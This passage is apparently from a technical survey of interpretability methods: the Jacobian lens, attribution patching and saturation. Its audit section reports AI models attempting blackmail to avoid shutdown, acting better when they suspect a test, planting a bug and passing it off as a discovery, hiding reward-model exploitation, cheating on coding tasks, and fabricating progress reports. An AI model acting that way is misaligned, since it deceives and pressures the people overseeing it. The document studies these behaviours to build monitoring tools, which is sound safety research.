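The test design somewhat favored the lens. Every target concept was a single token, the only kind the lens can output, and a hit at any layer counted. The score also measures how often the right word appears, without penalizing misleading words that appear beside it. An auditor who doesn't know the right word in advance has to worry about the misleading ones too.

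### Ablations and swaps

A word can appear in the readout without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing a J-lens vector changes the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

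Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that later layers compute with the intermediate concept, and that the swap doesn't just change the answer directly because the "spider" vector already contains some "8". Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often. On the same kind of question, ablating a J-lens vector shifted the output distribution about twice as far as ablating the other lenses' directions.

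Another check intervened without using J-lens vectors. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the lens readout, 21 reached first place about 71 percent of the way through the network, and 42 did so at about 79 percent. The researchers then changed each of these intermediate results by adding the difference between average activations for two values. Changing 21 flipped the answer at around 71 percent, and changing 42 flipped it at around 79 percent, so the lens had put both steps at the right depth.

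The results were less consistent when one swap had to change several things at once. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the capital, the language and the continent, but only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of "three" may not lie along the J-lens vector for "three". Either way, an auditor who intervenes on the J-lens vector for a concept will sometimes fail to change how the model uses that concept.

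Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept the lens captures. They recorded the activation after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a lens component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They used each part in turn to swap in a different item.

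| Direction of the swap | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the item | 88% |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also held the item's lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network, the remainder had no effect at all.

This striking contrast comes from a test that favoured the J-lens vectors, since the researchers built them from effects on output words and the task was to output a word. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size, whereas a component with 6 or 7 percent of the variance naturally has only about a quarter of the vector's length. The comparison therefore shows how strongly the lens directions affect the output at equal size, not how much they contribute at their natural strength.

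A harder version used 90 two-step questions in which the concept is an intermediate step that the model never states. The lens component held about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. The remainder's rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the lens coordinates fixed, so most of its influence seems to pass through J-lens vectors later in the model. This is better evidence that the lens finds something the model reasons with, though the remainder's effect at any single layer is too large to ignore.

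A lens readout can include a concept that plays no part in the behaviour under study and omit one that does. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so its presence alone could not show which behaviour depended on it. In another task, the model broke lines at roughly the right column while no number appeared in the readout, although numbers did appear when it was asked how long the line was.

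### Audits of Claude models

The audit with the most direct test used a well-known scenario in which an AI assistant, reading a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement. Early in the prompt it also listed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised a test.

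Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the J-lens vectors of 28 tokens related to testing and artificiality, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With the vectors ablated, the model said in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

The first change is partly expected, since the ablation removed the directions that lead to those words. The rise in blackmail is more informative because the ablation did not target blackmail. It suggests that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, which a developer would want to know before trusting the test's results. However, the ablated model was compared with the intact model, not with one that had lost 28 unrelated directions, so some of the effect could come from general disruption. In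 most of the ablated runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

In another case, an auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model left the results out of its answer and reported made-up interpretability progress. Within the search results, the lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text that it retrieves. This fits well with the model's omission of the results, but it is only one transcript, and they did not report ablating those words to see whether the model would then have mentioned the results.

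The lens gave similar readings on transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. "Fake" is easy to accept because the model's next action confirms it, but nothing the model did afterwards could confirm "panic" in the same way.

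Model organisms allow a cleaner comparison because researchers know what behavior they trained into them. One had learned that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words, even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word in the model that had it.

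However, the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the words on the list were ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have overlooked "reward". The result shows that the hidden objective leaves a trace in the readout, but not that someone would have discovered it there.

A second model organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the readout. These words were common in the cheating model's readout and almost absent from a clean baseline's. But they were already common at an earlier stage, when the model had been trained only on synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. This could make the lens useful as an early warning,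 but it could also mean that the lens picks up the topics of recent training documents as well as the model's intentions.

Reading lists by hand does not scale, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried a single score for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. At each position, they took the average log-probability that the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with natural language autoencoders, which had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. A randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. The two tools therefore agree fairly well, but neither is known to be right. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 test suites, clearly on eight. Because fewer than one in 400 positions was flagged,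 an alarm based on this score would probably produce far more false positives than true ones.

### Other audits and the JADR protocol

Researchers elsewhere quickly adopted the lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses it to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. A long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives it its own section alongside the logit lens and the tuned lens.

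*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) turns the lens into the Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition (JADR), a standardised test of whether a model recognises dangerous requests. The test reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model responds. At every layer, it takes the top 100 words of the readout and counts how many are on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality. The main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher total count than a randomly chosen safe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

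The dangerous set has 313 forbidden requests. The safe set has 320 harmless requests that use alarming words, so a model that only echoed those words would do badly. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 9B and five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, including one with extra safety training and one with the direction that produces refusals removed. A separate grading model judged whether the actual responses were harmful.

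| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful responses to dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The model without refusals stands out on both measures, and Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that its safety is broken at the level of representation. The score doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the word list mixes refusal with danger. A model that still recognises danger but no longer prepares to refuse would also score lower. Separate lists would have been more informative, especially since Prosvirnin and colleagues cite research showing that harmfulness and refusal lie along different directions in a model.

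Among the other models, the score is a poor guide to behaviour. The two intact 4B models differ by 0.003 on SafetyAUC, but one gives harmful responses seven times as often as the other. Part of the difference in harmful responses may come from the grader. The model with extra safety training learned to say that a request is illegal and then offer an alternative, and Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader often mistook the alternative for harmful help.

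Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested whether compressing a model damages its recognition of danger. Storing the weights with 8 bits each changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. With 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 0.041, yet its share of harmful responses also fell slightly, from 20.4 to 18.8 percent. A parallel score for words of compliance was even harder to interpret. For Gemma 2 9B, it tended to be higher on dangerous prompts, even though the model refused 96 percent of them. This is probably because polite refusals share vocabulary with offers of help. They describe JADR as a screen to run before behavioural tests and say that passing it does not certify a model as safe.

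Developers' safety documents show where a tool like the Jacobian lens would be useful. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes experiments with activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) and sparse autoencoder features, as well as attribution graphs. Gurnee and colleagues published their examples from the audit of the same model in July. In June, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An auditor would most want a reliable readout for claims like this, about what a model recognises while it acts.

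### What the lens cannot read

The most obvious restriction is vocabulary, because each J-lens vector belongs to one token. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. A concept without a short name may spread over many tokens or not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues' extension, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words, including some that span several tokens. Like the T-lens from Anthropic's incident investigation, it uses average activations instead of derivatives. It worked on questions whose hidden step was a longer word, where the Jacobian lens failed. It also sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

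The readout also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. A list with "threat", "self" and "shutdown" doesn't show who is threatening whom, so the same words may fit both an innocent interpretation and an alarming one.

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or they may hold plenty in a form that an average Jacobian across so many later layers fails to translate. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They also cannot make sense of some readouts from the middle layers, and they have not measured how often this happens.

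They recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that deserve a closer look, since it requires only one matrix multiplication per layer, but they do not call it sufficient for monitoring. A plan whose central idea has no one-word name might never appear clearly in the list. And if training has reinforced a harmful behaviour until it is automatic, the model might carry it out with nothing showing in the readout, as happens when it breaks lines at the right column.

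## Saturation: when a small change has no effect but the feature matters

All of these measures start from a slope, and the slope can be zero along a feature that the output depends on. The standard illustration has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

At the point (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2, but the output is capped at 1. A small change to either input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is (0, 0), even though setting both inputs to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This is the saturation problem that critics of saliency maps raise.

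Deleting one input at a time also fails at (1, 1). Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A researcher who deleted one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though each deletion is a real intervention with no approximation. The gradient fails because the function is flat around (1, 1), whereas single deletions fail because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. A better derivative-based method can deal with the flatness, but detecting the redundancy requires changing several inputs at once.

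Language models have roughly this kind of redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later parts of a model often make up for the loss of an attention head, in many models and on ordinary pretraining text. The study covers only each head's direct effect on the output, so it doesn't show how much repair happens along indirect routes.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to get around flat regions. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

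(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the line passes through the points (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Until t reaches 0.5, the sum is below 1 and both slopes are 1, and after that both slopes are 0. The average slope is therefore 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the output's increase from its baseline value.

The scores depend on the baseline. If the line starts at (1, 0), where the output is already 1, it stays on the flat part and both scores are 0. Those scores are correct for that baseline, since the output is the same at (1, 0) and (1, 1). A black baseline likewise gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the pixel contributes. DeepLIFT, another method from 2017, also compares the input with a reference, but it passes differences back through the network layer by layer instead of averaging slopes along a path.

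Nobody knows what the "absence" of an activation inside a model should look like, but in a patching experiment, the activation from the other run is a natural baseline. The obstacle in these experiments is usually the amount of computation.

### The argument that activation-space measures inherit the failure

The argument has three premises:

- The measure uses only slopes at the activations that the model actually produced.
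- The model has flat regions in which features nevertheless matter.
- The auditor's question is about a change of substantial size, such as removing the feature.

If all of them hold, a measure can give almost no score to a feature on which the behaviour depends.

Attribution patching and latent attribution are local because each uses one gradient, taken at the activations of one run. OpenAI's version of latent attribution also introduces another flat region because it differentiates the loss on a completion, which is nearly flat wherever the model is almost certain of the next token. Suppose a token's logit is 8 higher than that of the only other plausible token, which gives it a probability of 0.9997. The linear estimate is that lowering this lead by 10 would increase the loss by 0.003, but the true increase is 2.13. Latents that make part of a harmful completion nearly certain may therefore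 receive low attribution scores. The difference between two logits, which Nanda used in the example of John and Mary, doesn't flatten in this way.

TCAV is local too, but it has an advantage here because it uses only the sign of the slope and ignores its size. A slope of 0.0003 counts as much as a slope of 3, so a concept can be nearly saturated in every photograph and still score 1. Saturation removes a photograph from the count only where the slope is exactly zero, as on the zero side of a ReLU. However, the sign of a very small slope may depend on something unimportant, so a high score for a nearly saturated concept is not necessarily trustworthy.

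Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights, so a weight of 0.9997 multiplies whatever the head moves, and saturated attention does not produce a misleading zero. A feature above its threshold also passes its input on linearly. But the graph omits the scores that determine where a head attends, as in the passage about Aunt Sally.

### Saturated attention

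Flat regions in a language model are easiest to see in attention. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a key is the score for that key's position, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve as its score changes, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

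Suppose a position's attention score is 8 units above the rest, so its attention weight is sigmoid(8) = 0.9997. The slope of the sigmoid there is about 0.0003. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the linear estimate of the change in weight is −0.003, but the weight actually falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 250, so a ranking based on it would put this key near the bottom even though the key determined where the head attended.

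The gradient estimate is much more accurate for the same patch in reverse. At a score of −2 the slope is 0.105, so raising the score by 10 gives an estimate of +1.05, against a true change of +0.88. An error of 19 percent would hardly change a ranking. Taking the gradient from the other run can therefore help, although patching in the opposite direction changes what the experiment tests.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They used a pair of prompts in which the model names the country of a city, Barcelona in one and Beijing in the other, and compared each component's estimated rank with its true rank. Many of the worst underestimates were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a great deal. The revised method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only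 from that point on:

estimated effect = (true change in attention weights) · (gradient with respect to attention weights)

If the output rises by 2 for each unit of attention, the estimate in the example becomes −0.88 × 2 = −1.76, compared with −0.007 from ordinary attribution patching. Recomputing the weights for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. This change accounted for most of the improvement in the test with cities, but it does not correct for flat regions further downstream.

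AtP* also corrects some near-zero scores caused by cancellation rather than flatness. A component can raise the output directly while lowering it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 4 percent, the estimated total is almost zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This recovered three neurons that the plain method had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred among its indirect effects.

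Since no correction finds everything, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components that the method ranked low. They use the results to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component that the ranking missed. An auditor needs a check like this to claim that nothing important is missing, whichever gradient method she uses.

### Redundant attention

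Attention can have the same redundancy as min(x₁ + x₂, 1). Attention weights must add up to 1, so lowering one score moves weight to other positions. If those positions carry the same information, the output barely changes and the gradient for an influential score vanishes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

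Suppose an attention head has three positions. Two have a score of 8 and a value of 1, and the third has a score of 0 and a value of 0. The head's output is 0.9998. Lowering one of the high scores by 10 only reduces the output to 0.9997, because nearly all the attention weight moves to the other high-scoring position. Lowering both by 10 reduces it to 0.21. AtP*'s exact softmax calculation misses this joint effect because it changes one key at a time, and changing either key alone does make almost no difference.

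Edin and colleagues instead alter the backward pass. When computing gradients, their method, GIM, adjusts the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply the softmax concentrates on the highest score. It also holds the normalization steps fixed and normalizes the gradients. They report state-of-the-art results at locating circuits. Zhang and Wang, however, found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible, because Zhang and Wang scored each method against the effect of patching one head at a time. Redundant heads appear unimportant when patched alone, so a method that gives them credit should disagree with that measure.

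### The size of the errors

Saturation is more than a minor worry because the linear estimates can be inaccurate across much of a model. Syed and colleagues checked them in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. Across the model's connections, a straight line relating estimated to actual patching effects explained only 27 percent of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope of 0.53 suggests that the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been.

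To see why, they moved one connection's activation gradually from its original value to its replacement. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large an effect. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way. One extra patch is enough to rule out an overestimate like this, but an R² of 0.27 is also low enough that important connections could score near zero, which is the more harmful error.

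Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. If δ = a′ − a is the change in the activation, the leading error of attribution patching is

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The Hessian describes how the slope itself changes. One extra backward pass yields δᵀHδ without computing the whole matrix, and adding half of it to the estimate gives a second-order correction. When δ is large, they divide the patch into several steps and correct at each one.

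A repair that takes less compute would correct only for the nonlinear function of the neuron being patched, but Zhang and Wang found that this makes the estimate worse. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it, and corrections based on the neuron alone gave errors above 750 percent. They suggest that AtP*'s repair is incomplete for a similar reason, but they didn't include AtP* in their error comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the exact softmax would have helped.

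The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing between names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
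| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The corrections work well on names, except in Pythia-410M, where the patch is so large that a single step overshoots. They hardly help on factual recall. This is odd because the slopes along the full path from a to a′ must add up exactly to the true effect. Either the output changes abruptly between the sampled points, or the estimate differs from the measurement for some reason other than curvature. Integrated gradients with ten steps did no better on a smaller Gemma model, where it left an error of 41 percent. Running it separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

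Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4. Earlier research had identified this head as a detector of repeated names. It ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. They treat any score above 0.3 as suspect, and this head scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the components it flagged were false positives. Computing the score requires computing the one-step correction, so the score saves work only when the next step takes more compute than that, such as a real patch.

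### Slopes taken along the way

Where saturation is deep, curvature at the starting point is no better a guide than slope. The attention weight that starts at 0.9997 is on such a flat part of the curve that its second derivative is tiny too. These are the estimates for lowering its score by 10:

| Information used | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| Slope at the start | −0.003 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | −0.020 |
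| Slope at the midpoint | −0.45 |
| Slope and curvature at five points | −0.95 |
| True change | −0.88 |

The reliability score at the start is 5, far above the threshold, so it would flag the estimate even though the one-step correction does not fix it. The methods that do much better all use slopes at other points along the path.

The midpoint is a sensible choice when there is time for only one gradient. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the gradient halfway between the states of two runs in its first-order analysis of patching. For a function with constant curvature, the midpoint slope gives the exact effect. In the earlier example of attribution patching, component B contributed B² and fell from 3 to 2. The slope at 3 gave an estimated effect of −6, but the slope at 2.5 is 5, which gives the true effect of −5. However, placing each component at its own midpoint requires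 a separate run for each one, which removes most of attribution patching's speed advantage.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

Flatness also occurs outside attention. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) reports regions of activation space within which small changes barely affect a transformer's output. The output is highly sensitive to small changes at the boundaries between regions. Prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region, and activations from the same region lead to similar predictions. The regions become more sharply defined with further training and in larger models, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in frontier models.

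*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings, which they varied from entirely one country to entirely the other. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the activations in later layers mostly settled on one country for each sentence.

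A model that behaves like this has flat regions where features matter. Near either end of the range, changing the blend slightly has almost no effect on the later layers, but changing it enough replaces one country with another. A derivative with respect to an early activation passes through the layers that produce this switch, whereas a derivative with respect to a later activation starts after them. The failure inherited from saliency maps should therefore be worse in early layers, although some flatness probably remains everywhere.

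Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found a pattern consistent with this for the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B. The error from replacing the remaining layers with a linear map shrinks as the starting layer gets closer to the final one. They attribute the lens's poor readouts in early layers partly to this error and partly to a separate one that arises when activations are not Gaussian.

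### Reading contents with the Jacobian lens

For the Jacobian lens, the most doubtful premise is that the auditor is asking about a large change. An auditor reading the lens's list of words may just want to know what the activation holds at that layer, and a very small change can be better for that purpose. A large increase in "spider" might trigger all the later layers' computations about spiders, including the recall of eight legs. A tiny increase leaves inactive computations inactive, so the readout should stay closer to the concept itself.

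As a toy example, suppose "spider" has strength s at some layer, and a later unit adds max(0, s − 5) to the score for "eight". At s = 2, the slope of that contribution is zero, so a small change in "spider" leaves "eight" out of the readout, even though raising s by 6 would add 3 to the score. At s = 7, the unit is already active, so even a small increase in "spider" raises the score for "eight".

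The argument therefore applies only to computations that are inactive when researchers take the derivative. Units in later layers that are already active respond in proportion to the change, and the Jacobian includes their responses. So Gurnee and colleagues had to use the timing of their swaps to check that the J-lens vector for "spider" was not working mainly through a component for "8".

There is also a mathematical reason not to put too much weight on the changes being infinitesimal. Yan and colleagues use a known theorem to show that, if activations were Gaussian, the average of the local Jacobians would equal the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression. That regression is fitted to the actual differences between activations, so in this special case infinitesimal changes would provide no information beyond what those larger differences provide. Real activations are not Gaussian,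 however, and the result treats the later activation as a function of the earlier one alone, while in a transformer it also depends on other positions. The lens's success at finding intermediate concepts is therefore an experimental finding about real models that could not have been derived from the use of small changes alone.

The readout also multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation. Using the result to predict what would happen if the activation vanished would mean extrapolating very far from a local slope. Ranking words requires less accuracy, because the final normalization removes the overall scale of the result. If saturation shrank the slopes for all words by the same factor, the list would stay the same. Saturation distorts the list only when it flattens the slopes for some words more than others.

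The slopes also come from texts other than the transcript under audit, so a concept that is saturated in the transcript may still have a substantial slope in those texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. The average is therefore most likely to miss concepts that are saturated almost whenever they appear.

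### Steering and ablation

An auditor who steers with a J-lens vector or ablates it makes a finite change, so the defence based on small changes no longer applies. The evidence from swaps is mixed. More swaps succeeded when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength. In many of the failures at normal strength, the intended answer had moved up the ranking without reaching the top. Gurnee and colleagues infer that these swaps pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

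That explanation is plausible, but the rise in successes is not evidence of saturation. A larger push would change the top answer more often even in a perfectly linear model, because the answer changes only when one score overtakes another. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swaps failed mostly when the activation had little similarity to the original concept's J-lens vector before the swap. If the model stores a concept mainly along some other direction, pushing harder along the J-lens vector is a poor substitute for changing the activation along that direction.

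In another experiment, removing a vector sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. They then asked it to name either that country or a different one. A J-lens vector points toward saying its word, so removing the vector for "France" should make the model less likely to say "France". In late layers, the removal had this effect under both instructions. In earlier layers, the model could still name the country when asked, but when told to name a different one, it said the forbidden word about five times as often as before. The early representation of "France" apparently helps the model avoid the word.

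An auditor who used the lens to predict the effect of ablation would have gotten the sign wrong here. The change may have been too large for the slope to predict its effect, but the slope on these prompts could also have the opposite sign from the average over a thousand ordinary texts. In that case, even a tiny change would have had the unexpected effect.

A large effect from steering can be misleading too. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying one learned direction from another run can move a model's output further than copying the entire state. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction moved the answer three times as far. The rest of the state normally counteracts the direction's effect, and copying only the direction leaves that out. They trace most of the excess to training objectives that reward a larger effect. Researchers don't train J-lens vectors that way, but they do derive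 them from effects on the output, so some of the same caution seems appropriate.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a variant of the lens that holds the attention weights fixed when computing the Jacobian, so that a change in the activation can affect what each head moves but not where it attends. Their qualitative results held, and ablating the resulting vectors sometimes had a larger effect. The lens therefore apparently doesn't depend much on the slopes of attention weights, which saturation is known to corrupt. This also means that an auditor may learn little from the lens, as with an attribution graph, about why a head attended to one position over another.

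### Sweeping the size of the change

Researchers can test for saturation directly by changing an activation by larger and larger amounts and comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. For a direction v and a step of size α,

predicted effect = α ∇m(a) · v

actual effect = m(a + αv) − m(a)

For the attention weight that starts at 0.9997, lowering the score gives these results:

| Score lowered by | Predicted change in weight | Actual change in weight | Actual ÷ predicted |
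|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0003 | −0.0006 | 1.7 |
| 4 | −0.001 | −0.018 | 13 |
| 8 | −0.003 | −0.50 | 186 |
| 10 | −0.003 | −0.88 | 263 |

The two columns must agree for small enough steps if the gradient is correct, so a close match there confirms only that the code works. The sweep has to reach the changes the auditor cares about. For an ablation, it has to reach zero or the average activation. For attribution patching, it should end at the activation from the other run, and for steering, at the greatest steering strength anyone plans to use.

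The shape of the curve helps identify the error. When the actual effect grows larger than predicted, as in the table, the starting point is probably saturated and the measure will miss important features. When the effect levels off, as it did for Syed and colleagues, the measure will produce false positives, which can be removed by running the actual patches. A change of sign is worse than either because it makes both the direction and the size of the predicted effect unreliable.

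For the Jacobian lens, the comparison should include two predictions, one from the averaged Jacobian and one from the Jacobian of the prompt under study. If the prompt's own Jacobian predicts the effects of small changes correctly but fails for large ones, the error comes from the size of the change. If the two Jacobians already give different predictions, the error comes from averaging. Running this comparison on the prompts about France would show whether the unexpected effect of ablation was already present at the smallest step.

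A sweep along one direction can still miss redundancy. If x₁ and x₂ both start at 1, lowering either one alone to 0 leaves min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at 1. If both fall together, the output starts to drop once each is below 0.5. Researchers therefore need to sweep related features together, much as Gurnee and colleagues ablated 28 words about testing at once in the blackmail scenario.

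## What averaging over many contexts changes

The Jacobian lens can detect a concept that is saturated on the prompt being audited, because it averages slopes over about a thousand other texts. Suppose the slope along some direction is 0 in 90 percent of contexts, where the feature is saturated, and 2 in the other 10 percent. A gradient from one context would usually miss the feature, but the average slope is 0.2, so the feature stays visible. Averaging can also hide a feature. If the slope is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, the average is 0, even though the feature matters in every context and any single gradient would show it.

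Even in the saturated case, averaging only partly solves the problem. A slope can be zero because the feature has already had its full effect, or because nothing later in the network uses it on that prompt. The averaged matrix is the same either way, so the lens gives the feature the same weight. A weight of 0.2 is also easy to overlook if other directions have average slopes of 1 or 2.

### SmoothGrad

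Averaging gradients is an old idea. SmoothGrad, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇S(x + noise)

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image was meant to produce cleaner saliency maps, because a deep network's gradient can change sharply between images that look the same. Averaging also helps with saturation, but only if the noise is strong enough to move some copies out of the flat region. For example, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) has a gradient of zero at (1, 1). If the noise on each input has a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum falls below 1 in about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so the average slope is 0.0002. With a standard deviation of 1, the average slope is 0.24, but noise as large as the inputs would obscure most of a photograph.

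SmoothGrad computes a new average for each image, using noisy copies of that image. The Jacobian lens averages over different texts, so it can include contexts far from the flat region. But it then applies the same matrix to every prompt, so its slopes do not describe the particular prompt being examined.

### Directions that survive the average

Ostrow and colleagues warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose the Jacobian triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged in one context, and does the reverse in another. Each matrix has a direction that it amplifies most, but their average doubles both coordinates and has no such direction. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, using texts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to recipes. When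 they plotted how strongly each matrix amplifies its leading directions, the average was distinct from the individual matrices.

To find out what the average keeps, they considered a small push of length 1 along a direction v and split the averaged response into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

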